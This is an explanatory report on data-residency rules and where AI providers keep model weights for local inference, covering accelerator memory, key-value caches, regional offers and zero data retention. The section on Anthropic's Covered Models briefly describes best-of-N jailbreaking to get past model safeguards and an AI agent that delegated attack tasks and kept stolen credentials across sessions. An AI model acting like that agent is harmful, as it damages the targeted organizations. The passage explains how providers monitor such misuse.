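Bank supervisors can create pressure for local inference without ordering it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to state in their contracts where a technology supplier provides its services and where it stores and processes data. For important functions, the contracts must also give them and their supervisors the right to inspect the supplier. The act does not generally require the data to be in Europe, but a compliance officer may prefer a data center in Frankfurt to having to explain one in Virginia to the supervisor. The bank may then present this preference to the supplier as a regulatory requirement. A contract that names the locations, requires notice of any change and gives a workable right of inspection may be enough to satisfy the supervisor.

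Procurement teams may copy criteria written for another buyer. A city government that borrows the European Commission's framework for its own cloud tenders, for example, also adopts the framework's requirement for processing in Europe, whether or not the city's data needs it. The framework allows officials to assess a bidder on its answers, supporting evidence or public documentation, so a bidder could do badly if its own help page states that text extraction may happen outside the region.

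The Cloud and AI Development Act could have a similar effect on private companies. Inside Global Tech notes that companies in critical sectors could carry out the same kind of risk assessment as governments, and that the Commission could later make the assessment compulsory for some of them. The Commission expects private buyers in regulated industries to imitate public ones, so hospitals and banks may start asking for level 2 services before any law requires them to.

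Cautious lawyers have a different reason for wanting inference in Europe. They have seen two transatlantic data agreements struck down and do not want to rewrite hundreds of contracts if a third one is. Inference in Europe reduces that risk because fewer transfers depend on the agreement. It offers much less protection against American surveillance and court orders, which were the subject of the litigation. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, wherever it is stored. An American company that runs its own model in Frankfurt is still subject to such orders, so a lawyer who is mainly worried about them should look first at who operates the service and what data that operator keeps.

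## Why inference needs readable weights beside the accelerators

Accelerators read a large part of a model's weights again for every word or so they produce, and they need those weights unencrypted. So if a hospital in Dubai is barred from processing patient records abroad, the developer can't keep the weights in Virginia and send them piece by piece to accelerators in Dubai as needed.

### Loading the model

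Weights are stored on disk as ordinary files. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) notes that someone must decrypt and deploy them before the model is useful. When a service starts, a server reads the files, decrypts them and copies the weights into the accelerators' high-speed memory.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that accelerators read the weights on every pass through the model but never change them, so a single copy can serve millions of requests. A developer that rents accelerators abroad therefore keeps a complete, unchanging copy of its model on another company's hardware for as long as the service runs.

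### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Software first divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters each in English. It then turns each token into a list of numbers. In Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, each list has 7,168 entries, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. The accelerators pass these lists through the model's 93 layers, multiplying them by each layer's weights. This produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks the next token of the answer from those with high scores.

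*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes two stages of inference. During prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt in one parallel pass. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, running the full model again for each token because each one depends on those before it.

During decode, the chips have to fetch weights from memory for every pass, since their multiplying circuits can hold only a tiny part of the model at once. Fetching takes far longer than multiplying. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait. The speed of the memory therefore sets a lower limit on the time each token takes:

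Minimum time per token = active weights in bytes ÷ reading speed in bytes per second

A model's active weights are the ones it uses to process a given token. Many large models, including Kimi K3, divide most of their layers into small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each such layer and chooses 16 for each token. Including the parts that every token uses, 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active for each token, or less than 4%. The rest still have to be in memory because the next token may need different experts.

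Providers can get more output from each fetch of the weights. They process many customers' requests together, so that one fetch serves them all. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports about 4.7 accepted tokens per pass for coding and 2.6 for tasks such as creative writing. Even with both techniques, the chips still read weights on every pass.

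### The cache that holds the user's text

The accelerators store results from prefill in a key-value cache so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for each new token. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how each attention layer (a layer that relates tokens to one another) stores two lists of numbers for every token. The layer uses the "key" to calculate how relevant that token is to later tokens, and the "value" contains the information it passes on to them. The cache normally sits in the same accelerator memory as the weights, and the chips reread it at every step.

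The cache is much larger than the text it represents. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces about 500 kB of cache per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). At that rate, a 10,000-token medical history, about 40 kB as text, becomes 5 GB of cache. Kimi K3 needs less cache because 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a list that grows with each token.

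The cache can reveal what a patient's file said, even though it looks nothing like the file. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) found that the cache's entries correspond one-to-one to the tokens of the user's text, so someone who obtains the cache may be able to reconstruct the prompt word for word. The accelerator's memory therefore holds both the model and the patient's history, and the data is processed wherever that memory is located.

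Large providers often run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines and send the cache from one to the other. Putting the prefill machines in Dubai and the decode machines in Virginia would still put the weights in Dubai, because both groups need the model. It would also send the patient's history to Virginia in the cache.

The cache can also remain after the request ends. vLLM can keep it in an external store so that a follow-up question does not have to start from the beginning. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that the company's service finds reusable cache more than 90% of the time in coding work. A supplier that relies on zero data retention, for example to satisfy India's payment rule, should therefore check where its caches are and when it deletes them.

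### Why encryption does not cover computation

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data on a network. Disks and cables can handle scrambled data as well as readable data. Inference, however, multiplies inputs by weights, and ordinary multiplication does not work on scrambled numbers. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 6, the chip should compute 3. If encryption has replaced the 0.5 with a random-looking value, multiplying 6 by that value gives a meaningless result.

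*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between GPUs and devices that only store or deliver data. For a GPU to work on code and data, the paper says, they must "ultimately be in plaintext within the GPU's device memory at runtime". Plaintext here means that the numbers are in the form the circuits calculate with. The prompt, the cache, the intermediate results and the answer must be readable to the chip in the same way.

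Jain and colleagues report that NVIDIA's security mode controls who can read a GPU's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about the H100 but states that its successor, the B100, also encrypts the memory. Even if it does, the chip must decrypt each weight before multiplying, so it needs access to the key. These features are part of confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation meant to keep a machine's operator from reading the data being processed on it. They affect who can read the weights, but the weights are still in the host country.

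OpenAI contrasts weights with valuable secrets that can stay permanently disconnected from the internet, such as the most important keys behind secure websites and a cryptocurrency owner's savings. A developer can also keep a spare copy of its weights offline, but a copy that serves customers has to be decrypted and connected to a machine that customers can reach.

### Moving the data and moving the weights

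Developers prefer to bring the data to the model because the data is much smaller, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (weights), each stored in 8 bits, or one byte. The whole model is then about 1 TB. Suppose also that each token uses 50 GB of the weights, and that a prompt has 10,000 tokens of four bytes each, or 40 kB.

The connection between the two countries carries 100 gigabits per second, which is 12.5 gigabytes per second. The calculation uses a memory bandwidth of 8 TB per second for the accelerator. NVIDIA lists 576 TB per second for its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, or 8 TB per second for each GPU.

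| What moves | Size | Over the 100 Gb/s link | From accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, once | 40 kB | 3.2 microseconds | 5 nanoseconds |
| All the weights, once | 1 TB | 80 seconds | 0.125 seconds |
| The active weights, for every output token | 50 GB | 4 seconds | 6.25 milliseconds |

Distance delays anything sent over the link. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km per second, and Virginia is more than 11,000 km from Dubai, so a prompt and its answer each take at least 55 milliseconds to travel between them. Real cables take longer routes, but even a total delay of a fifth of a second is hard to notice when the answer takes several seconds to generate.

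Copying all the weights once is also practical, so bandwidth does little to stop a developer from installing a model abroad or a thief with a fast connection from taking one. Streaming the weights from Virginia to Dubai for every token is impractical, because a 500-token answer would take 33 minutes, compared with about three seconds from local memory.

The comparison understates streaming's disadvantage. A GB300 has about 280 GB of memory, so the example model needs at least four of them. They can read their shares of the weights in parallel, which brings the reading time below two milliseconds per token.

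Faster networks would not close the gap soon. NVIDIA's rack has 800 gigabits per second of network capacity for each GPU. Even at that speed all the way from Virginia, each token would take half a second, 80 times as long as reading the weights from one GPU's memory. Memory is also getting faster. NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth of its newer Rubin GPU as 19.2 TB per second on its product page and up to 22 TB per second on another page, so reading 50 GB takes between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds.

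Processing requests together would help the provider more than the hospital. One fetch could serve a hundred users, but each would still wait at least four seconds for every token. They would probably wait longer, because different requests use different experts, and a large group could need most of the full terabyte on each pass. Speculative decoding would help the hospital more. If the extra tokens did not need extra experts, the 500-token answer would take about seven minutes at 4.7 tokens per pass.

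Streaming also offers the developer almost no protection. Together, the tokens of a long prompt use nearly all of a model's experts, so most of the weights would cross the border before the first word of the answer appeared. Encrypting the link would not help, because the chips in Dubai need the weights in readable form. Anyone who could read those chips' memory could save the pieces as they arrived and assemble a working model. If the operator kept the pieces in memory to save time on the next request, it would have an ordinary local copy.

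### Kimi K3 as a real case

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the size of their best models, so the figures for the example model are assumptions. Kimi K3's size is public. Most of its 2.8 trillion weights take up 4 bits each. If all of them did, the total would be 1.4 TB, but the files come to about 1.56 TB, according to Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* attributes the difference to the parts of the model that are not in the 4-bit format, including the attention layers, and to the extra data needed to scale each group of 32 4-bit weights. Sending the files over the 100-gigabit link would take a little over two minutes.

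Kimi K3's published dimensions suggest that it reads about 135 GB of weights for each token. Each expert consists of three blocks of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or about 33 million. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers come to 49 billion weights, or about 26 GB at slightly more than 4 bits each. The other 55 billion active weights add 110 GB if they take up 16 bits each. The estimate is probably close, because the same assumptions reproduce the 1.56 TB size of the files. Streaming that much would take about 11 seconds per token.

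vLLM measured the model's actual speed on 16 GB300 GPUs. Without speculative decoding, a single user received 118 tokens per second, or one every 8.5 milliseconds. This is about 1,300 times as fast as streaming, but it is also well short of what the memory allows, since 16 such GPUs could in principle read 135 GB in about one millisecond.

Communication between the chips probably explains much of the difference. No single GPU can hold Kimi K3, so the GPUs must keep exchanging partial results. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated the model in 192 configurations that differed in how the chips were connected and how they divided the work. Completion times ranged from 0.23 to 3.55 seconds, and communication took 89% of the time on average. That average includes some poor designs, but even the good ones are meant for chips that are close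 together.

The accelerators therefore have to be near one another as well as near the weights. In a simple arrangement that vLLM describes, the chips combine their results twice in every layer, or 186 times for each pass through Kimi K3. If half of the chips were in Dubai and half in Virginia, the 55-millisecond delay alone would add about ten seconds to every pass. A developer could reduce the crossings by putting whole layers in one place or the other, as split inference does, but a service that spread each layer over two countries would be too slow to use.

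Kimi K3 also gives an idea of the hardware a country needs. vLLM reports that the model barely fits on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, and that it needs at least 16 GPUs of the previous generation. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, because large groups of closely connected chips run the model more efficiently. The smaller setups are enough for a pilot, but a national health service should plan on at least 64 accelerators.

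Many countries have no accelerators to rent. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, Gomes writes, an organization usually has to choose between running a limited model on conventional servers and sending its data to a provider abroad. If a country without GPUs forbids processing abroad, its hospitals cannot use a frontier model until someone builds a data center with GPUs there, even if a developer is willing to send the weights.

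### The argument in premises

The case for moving a closed model's weights rests on four premises.

1. The customer wants a particular closed frontier model, and the developer is willing to supply it.
2. Inference brings the data and the weights together, both in readable form, on accelerators that are close to one another.
3. Sending the data to the weights is cheap and fast, so the developer would do that if it were free to.
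4. A rule forbids the data from leaving the country.

The accelerators therefore have to be in the country, and a readable copy of the weights has to go to them. This conclusion does not depend on the third premise, that sending data is cheap and fast, which explains why the weights would otherwise have stayed in their home country. On a ship with a poor connection, for instance, sending data is slow and expensive, so the model has to be on board whatever the law requires.

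If the customer accepts an open-weight model, the first premise doesn't hold, and no secret weights have to move. The developer can also refuse to deploy its model in the customer's country, in which case the weights stay in the developer's country and the customer goes without the model. OpenAI reviews deployments beforehand because it considers the risks of some advanced models incompatible with certain environments.

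Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation challenge the second premise because they let machines compute on data they cannot read. Split inference also challenges it, by running some layers in one country and the rest in the other.

The fourth premise is often false. Of the six laws compared earlier, only the Emirates' health data law generally forbids processing abroad, and it has exceptions. A customer may also be able to remove personal details so that the rule no longer covers the data it sends, or to use a data embassy where the law allows it. For most customers, checking the rule is the easiest way to avoid moving the weights, because it needs no new technology.

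Confidential computing leaves all four premises in place, since the weights still go abroad.

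## Checking whether a regional service holds a copy of the weights

A provider that runs a closed model in a country needs a copy of the weights there, because accelerators need readable weights beside them. But providers' help pages and announcements mostly describe what happens to customers' data, so readers usually have to infer where the weights are from those promises, by asking five questions in order.

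1. Where does the provider store the data? The answer matters for a storage-only rule, but it is no evidence about the weights.
2. Where do the accelerators run? A commitment to run inference in a country implies a copy of the model there.
3. Can the provider send requests elsewhere? If so, a local address does not imply a local copy.
4. Which models does the commitment cover? It implies copies of those models only.
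5. What still leaves the country? This doesn't affect the weights, but it may decide whether the buyer complies with the law.

### Where the data is stored

OpenAI let business customers store data in Europe from February 2025 and in nine more countries from that October, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates. It publicized the wider choice a month later in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025). The news was easy to misread as covering inference. VentureBeat first reported that customers could have their data "processed in" ten regions, then explained that the option covered only data at rest and that inference residency was available only in the United States.

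Smaller organizations have been able to choose to store their data in Europe since September 2026, according to ICTjournal's *OpenAI ouvre aux PME la résidence des données en Europe* (2026), but OpenAI offers inference residency for ChatGPT only to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers.

### Where the accelerators run

The most reliable terms to look for in a provider's documents are "inference" and "GPU execution". "Processing" is ambiguous because it may not include running the model. In February 2025, OpenAI told customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, that they could "process data in Europe" and that it would handle their requests in the region. It promised ChatGPT customers only storage there. If "process" included running the models on GPUs, OpenAI had models running in Europe almost a year before it first offered European inference for ChatGPT in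 January 2026.

The UAE followed in August 2026. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* describes it as the first country in the Middle East and North Africa with the option. On November 12, OpenAI began processing API requests in India, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026). OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT still lists India for storage only, so an Indian bank can have local inference in software it builds on the API but not in ChatGPT.

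A region may be much larger than a country. OpenAI defines Europe as the European Economic Area and Switzerland, which together include 31 countries, so its regional commitment does not guarantee a German agency that processing will take place in Germany. A reader can conclude only that the weights are in at least one of the 31. ChatGPT customers can check their inference region in the workspace settings, which list it separately from the storage region. A change of inference region applies only to new conversations.

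In November 2025, Microsoft said it would offer in-country processing for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, in 15 countries. It planned to start with Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom by the end of 2025. It planned to add Canada, Germany, Italy, Malaysia, Poland, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the UAE and the United States during 2026. A planned date doesn't show that a country holds a copy of the weights, so a buyer in Poland, for example, should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing that the option works for its account.

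Anthropic offers much less choice when it sells Claude, its family of models, directly. The *Data residency* page of its API documentation lists two settings for inference. The default, "global", lets Anthropic run the model in any available location, while "us" keeps it in the United States and costs 10% more than the standard price on Claude 4.6 and later models. Storage is available only in the United States. A European hospital therefore cannot get European inference from Anthropic's own API at any listed price.

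Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regional versions of Claude on Amazon's cloud in Europe, Canada, the Asia-Pacific and the United States, and on Google's in all of these except Canada. For Microsoft's cloud, the table lists only the United States and marks Europe as "coming soon". Yet on the same page, Anthropic tells European customers that they can choose country-specific deployment through all three. The cloud company's technical documentation is usually more specific, so it is a better source for a buyer.

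Customers can also run inference in their own buildings. On December 2, 2026, Amazon announced that customers could run Claude in their data centers on equipment that Amazon installs and operates, with the customer supplying the space and power. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) names Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, among the organizations looking to do this. If Amazon installs the equipment in their home countries, Claude's weights will be in Turkey and Brazil. Google also offers its closed Gemini models on customers' own hardware.

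### Whether requests can go elsewhere

A customer's software sends its requests to an endpoint, a network address that usually belongs to a particular region. The provider may accept a request at a local endpoint and process it in another region, a practice known as cross-region routing. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, documents this in unusual detail for Bedrock, its service for renting models from many developers. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three options:

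- With in-region inference, AWS processes the request in the one region that the customer specifies.
- With geographic routing, AWS may send it to any supported region in a larger area, such as the EU, Japan or India.
- With global routing, AWS may send it to any supported commercial region in the world.

The UAE shows why the difference matters. AWS opened a Bedrock endpoint there on September 29, 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now available in the Middle East (UAE) Region* (2025). On February 24, 2026, it made five Claude models available from the UAE and Bahrain. The headline of its announcement, *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models* (2026), included the words "in the Middle East Regions", which readers could take to mean that the models would run there. However, the table of regions listed the UAE and Bahrain as the source of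 requests and "Commercial Regions" as their destination.

If a hospital in Dubai used this service, its endpoint, logs and stored data would be in the UAE, but AWS would send its prompts wherever it had spare capacity. That would break the UAE's health data law unless an exception applied. The service doesn't require a copy of Claude in the UAE, and AWS still lists Claude as available there only through global routing. AWS runs two of Amazon's own models, Nova Pro and Nova Lite, within the region, so the hospital could use those under the same law.

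Programmers can often tell how requests are routed from the model name in the code. A name that begins with "global" indicates global routing, one that begins with "eu" or "us" indicates geographic routing, and one with no such prefix indicates in-region inference. AWS's sample code for the Middle East sets the region to the UAE but uses a model name that begins with "global". A lawyer who can't read the code can ask for the line that contains the model name.

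Geographic routing can also take data out of a country. AWS lets British customers send requests for Claude Opus 5.5 through its EU geography, but it also runs the model within its London region. A British hospital that must keep processing in the United Kingdom needs the London option. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026) reports that Canadian customers can call OpenAI's GPT-6 models from AWS's two Canadian regions, but that the processing takes place in North America, which could mean Virginia.

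Customers can check the documentation's claims about where a model runs. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that a request can fail if the customer's account policy blocks the region AWS tries to send it to. A hospital can therefore block every region but its own and see whether the service still works. Anthropic's API reports where the model ran in each response, which gives auditors a record, though one supplied by the provider.

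Response time is a weak independent check on where a model runs. A signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to travel between Dubai and Virginia by optical fiber, so a reply that reaches Dubai less than 110 milliseconds after the request was sent cannot have come from Virginia. A slower reply is inconclusive, because even a local model may take longer than that to start responding.

Price can also indicate where requests are processed. AWS charges its standard rates for geographic routing, but some models cost less with global routing, which gives a provider more freedom to use idle accelerators. If an offer matches the global price and does not mention a region, the buyer should assume that requests can leave the country.

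### Which models the commitment covers

Even a firm promise of local inference may cover only some of a provider's models and features. When OpenAI introduced inference residency in the UAE, it supported only GPT-5.2. The help page now lists GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but nothing from the GPT-6 generation, which OpenAI already sells elsewhere. Customers in the UAE also lack image generation, searches of OpenAI's internal index and several other features. The page doesn't list supported models for Europe or the United States.

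The service in India offers a newer model but has more limits. Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026) reports that the local option covers only GPT-6 Luna. It accepts text and images but returns only text, and it doesn't work with OpenAI's hosted tools. The customer also needs zero data retention, an Indian project and the Indian endpoint. On Bedrock, AWS lists the same model for Mumbai only through global routing, so whether a regional service holds a copy of the weights can depend on which company sells the model.

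AWS's tables show a similar pattern for Claude. AWS offers in-region inference for Claude Opus 5 in the United States, Sweden, Ireland, South Korea, India and Australia, so the model's weights are in at least five countries outside the United States. *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur* (Blanco, 2026) reports that South Korea joined the list only on September 29, 2026. For the newer Opus 5.5, AWS offers in-region inference abroad only in London and Melbourne, though European customers can use EU routing and Japanese customers also have a geographic route. For Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, customers outside North America have only global routing.

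The strictest of Amazon's European offers has the weakest models. AWS opened the first region of its separately run European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. AWS's general table lists only Nova Pro and Nova Lite for that cloud, but the table is incomplete, since AWS's documentation page *Gemma 4 31B* lists that open-weight Google model there too. *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) reports that AWS added three Gemma 4 models in September and processes all requests for them in Germany. The 31B model has 30.7 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3.

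*AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, reported that in May Amazon had also announced plans to add Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. AWS's table does not yet list any of them for the sovereign cloud, but it also omits Gemma, so their absence is weak evidence. The table lists no version of Claude there either. A ministry that insists on this cloud may therefore have to give up frontier models, at least for now.

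### What the missing models reveal about motives

OpenAI may offer older models in the UAE because it doesn't want to put its most valuable weights in a country where it has less control over them. The list of models is consistent with that explanation but isn't enough to confirm it. Whatever the reason, the effect is that a thief in Abu Dhabi could steal GPT-5.5 from that service but not a GPT-6 model.

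AWS offers Kimi K3 to European customers only by global routing, as it does Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 models, even though anyone can download Kimi K3's weights and no one gains by keeping them out of Europe. A shortage of accelerators, weak demand or the work of setting up a new model could each explain why a model has no regional service. AWS also doesn't offer the GPT-6 models in its UAE region, even by global routing. Global routing wouldn't move any weights to the UAE, so the risk of placing a copy there doesn't explain the omission.

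OpenAI's list of models for the UAE went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna within a few months. This looks more like a delay than a fixed refusal to send newer models, though a company could deliberately wait to export a model until it was less valuable.

Better evidence will come as the UAE gets more hardware. Middle East AI News describes Stargate UAE, a project in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI's partners announced in May 2025, as a one-gigawatt computing hub. If the UAE had plenty of suitable accelerators and OpenAI still withheld its newest models from local inference, a hardware shortage would no longer be a good explanation, though security concerns, export rules and commercial choices would still be possible ones.

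### What still leaves the country

A local copy of the model does not keep all the data in the country. A hospital in Dubai could still break the health data law by uploading a patient's file as a PDF, because OpenAI's inference residency allows text extraction abroad.

The hospital could extract the text itself and paste it into the prompt. It should also turn off connections to outside applications and external web search, which remains available in the UAE unless an administrator disables it. The prompt might still pass through a routing server abroad. Only OpenAI can rule that out, so the hospital needs a written commitment from OpenAI that covers the whole path of the request. According to OpenAI's help page, customers who need stricter controls can ask about the company's plans for broader "compute residency".

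Logs can also leave the customer's region. In its announcement for the Middle East, AWS said that global routing does not store customer data in the destination region. But its documentation for geographic routing says that if AWS keeps prompts and responses to detect abuse, as it does for some models, it stores them in the destination region. AWS could therefore process a Frankfurt customer's request in Stockholm and store part of it there. This is lawful under the GDPR, but it would breach a contract that required storage in Germany.

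Tools can cause similar problems. Anthropic's setting for US inference controls only where the model runs. A separate setting determines where Anthropic converts images and executes code, and its only option is the United States. If Anthropic added European inference to its API without changing that setting, a European customer's images would still go to the United States.

### From the documents to the weights

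These documents are better evidence that a copy is present than that it is absent. If AWS promises in-region inference for a model in Mumbai and keeps that promise, the weights are in Mumbai. If it offers only global routing there, the weights may be in Mumbai or anywhere else that AWS runs the model. Providers may also hold copies for their own use or for customers with private contracts.

AWS lists the regions to which geographic routing can send each model's requests. A region cannot process a request without the weights, so the list roughly shows which regions hold a copy, although AWS might load a model in some of them only when demand requires it.

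The table covers the main offers in late 2026. The storage and inference columns list what the companies have stated, and the last column lists what follows from those statements.

| Offer | Storage (stated) | Inference (stated) | Local copy of the weights (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu with European inference residency | Europe | Europe | Yes, in at least one European country |
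| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu with UAE inference residency | UAE | UAE, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes, of those two models |
| ChatGPT with storage in Canada, Japan or India | In the country | No local commitment | Not shown |
| OpenAI's API in India | India, with zero data retention for prompts | India, with GPT-6 Luna | Yes, of that model |
| Anthropic's own API | United States | United States or anywhere | Yes in the United States, not shown elsewhere |
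| Claude Opus 5.5 on AWS, London in-region | London | London | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on AWS, called from Frankfurt with EU routing | Frankfurt, except possible abuse-detection data | Any supported region in the EU geography | Yes in that geography, but not necessarily in Germany |
| Claude on AWS, called from the UAE or Bahrain | The source region | Any supported commercial region | Not shown |
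| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU | Germany | Yes, of Nova Pro, Nova Lite and Gemma 4 |
| Claude on Amazon's equipment in a customer's data center | Storage equipment on the premises | On the premises | Yes, in the customer's building |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot with in-country processing | Under separate commitments | Planned for 15 countries by the end of 2026 | Yes, wherever the option is working |

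## Keeping the weights home by limiting or legally protecting the data sent

A hospital in a country with no copy of a frontier model may still be able to use the model lawfully. The model's provider can agree to keep no data after returning an answer. The hospital can remove identifying details from patient records before sending them, or use a small in-country model to process the records and send only general questions to the frontier model. It may also be able to send records to a location abroad that its country's law accepts, such as a shared regional hub or a data embassy.

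### Local storage with zero data retention

In the simplest arrangement, the hospital stores its records and saved chats in its own country and sends each prompt to accelerators abroad under a promise of zero data retention. OpenAI sells something close to this to API customers in Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and other countries, where it offers local data storage but not local processing. Customers must first get OpenAI's approval for either zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs but lets other features store data.

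The arrangement meets a local-copy rule and can meet a storage-only rule, but a local-processing rule prohibits it. Under a conditional-transfer rule such as the GDPR's, the hospital still needs a lawful way to send the data abroad.

Under a zero data retention arrangement, some features still store data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines the arrangement as not storing prompts or responses at rest after the company returns the response. But some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. A customer with zero data retention can usually still call these features, and Anthropic then stores the data under each feature's own policy. The newer versions of its web search tool run code by default, so a programmer could use a feature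 outside the arrangement without noticing. The hospital's lawyers therefore need a list of the features its programmers use as well as the contract.

A promise of zero data retention may also not cover every product. Anthropic's does not cover the ordinary chat interface of Claude Enterprise, so a hospital that negotiates zero data retention for its own software does not have that protection when its doctors use the chat app.

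Caches can also keep data longer than the law allows. Anthropic holds the key-value cache in memory and deletes it promptly when it expires. OpenAI may write an encrypted cache to storage on the GPU machines and keep it for up to 24 hours, even for customers with zero data retention. India's payment rule lets data stay abroad for at most 24 hours after the payment is processed. If a company sent a transaction for fraud analysis three hours after processing the payment, and the cache lasted the full 24 hours, the data would be deleted at least three hours late.

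Providers also make exceptions for suspected abuse. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. A storage-only rule may have no matching exception, so the parties should discuss these cases before signing.

A provider's promise of zero data retention still has legal value. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright suit. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations. Zero data retention protects a hospital less well against an order to start recording, and the hospital has no practical way to check that the provider deletes what it promised to.

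### Why Anthropic excludes its Covered Models

Zero data retention is hardest to get for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models for which Anthropic or its cloud partner must keep prompts and responses for at least 30 days. Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are generally available, while Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are limited to approved partners. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so customers can still use it with zero data retention.

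Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it cannot link the variations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more serious case from Anthropic's threat reports, in which an AI agent used in an operation against about 50 organizations delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

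A hospital under a storage-only rule cannot accept 30 days of storage abroad. Anthropic's own API would store the retained prompts in the United States, the only place where Anthropic offers storage. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's cloud, the prompts stay in the cloud company's environment, so the hospital would have to ask that company where it stores them.

Anthropic has offered some customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models, for their own internal business applications. The permanent solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta in November. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the retained prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of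 this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and report their findings to the customer's security team. Nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversations. Pogorelec adds that the reports contain no prompts or responses.

If the hospital can place that cloud account in its own country, the only lasting copy of its prompts will be there, which should satisfy a rule that covers only storage. But the system adds processing, because software now processes each prompt once to answer it and again to look for patterns. If the monitoring runs abroad, a hospital that relies on the GDPR's transfer rules should make sure its paperwork covers both steps.

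OpenAI is building a similar system called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a way to keep offering zero data retention while some competitors require customers to let them retain content. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. In its documentation, however, OpenAI still reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer after written notice. A hospital that cannot legally store data abroad should negotiate a long notice period, because such a notice would force it to stop using the model.

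The developer gives up evidence of misuse in return for keeping its weights at home. Its investigators can no longer read suspicious conversations, and it must rely on the customer to follow up on alerts. That works less well when the customer is misusing the model.

### Removing identities before sending

A hospital can also reduce what it sends. Redaction deletes identifying details, while pseudonymization replaces them with codes and keeps the key to the codes somewhere else. Ukraine's government app already removes personal data before it sends queries to Google's Gemini model. Suppose a hospital in Brest wants a foreign model to summarize this invented note:

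> Jeanne Kerbrat, born March 14, 1961, of 8 rue du Port, is the only woman among the island's harbor pilots. On June 3 she reported chest pain when climbing ladders. Her troponin was normal. She takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation. Her brother Yann died of a heart attack at 52.

1. Software on the hospital's own machines finds the direct identifiers, which are the two names, the date of birth and the address.
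2. It deletes the address and replaces each name with a code. It uses the same code every time, so that the model can tell the patient from her brother.
3. It makes other details less exact. The date of birth becomes an age, and June 3 becomes "day 0", from which the software counts any later dates.
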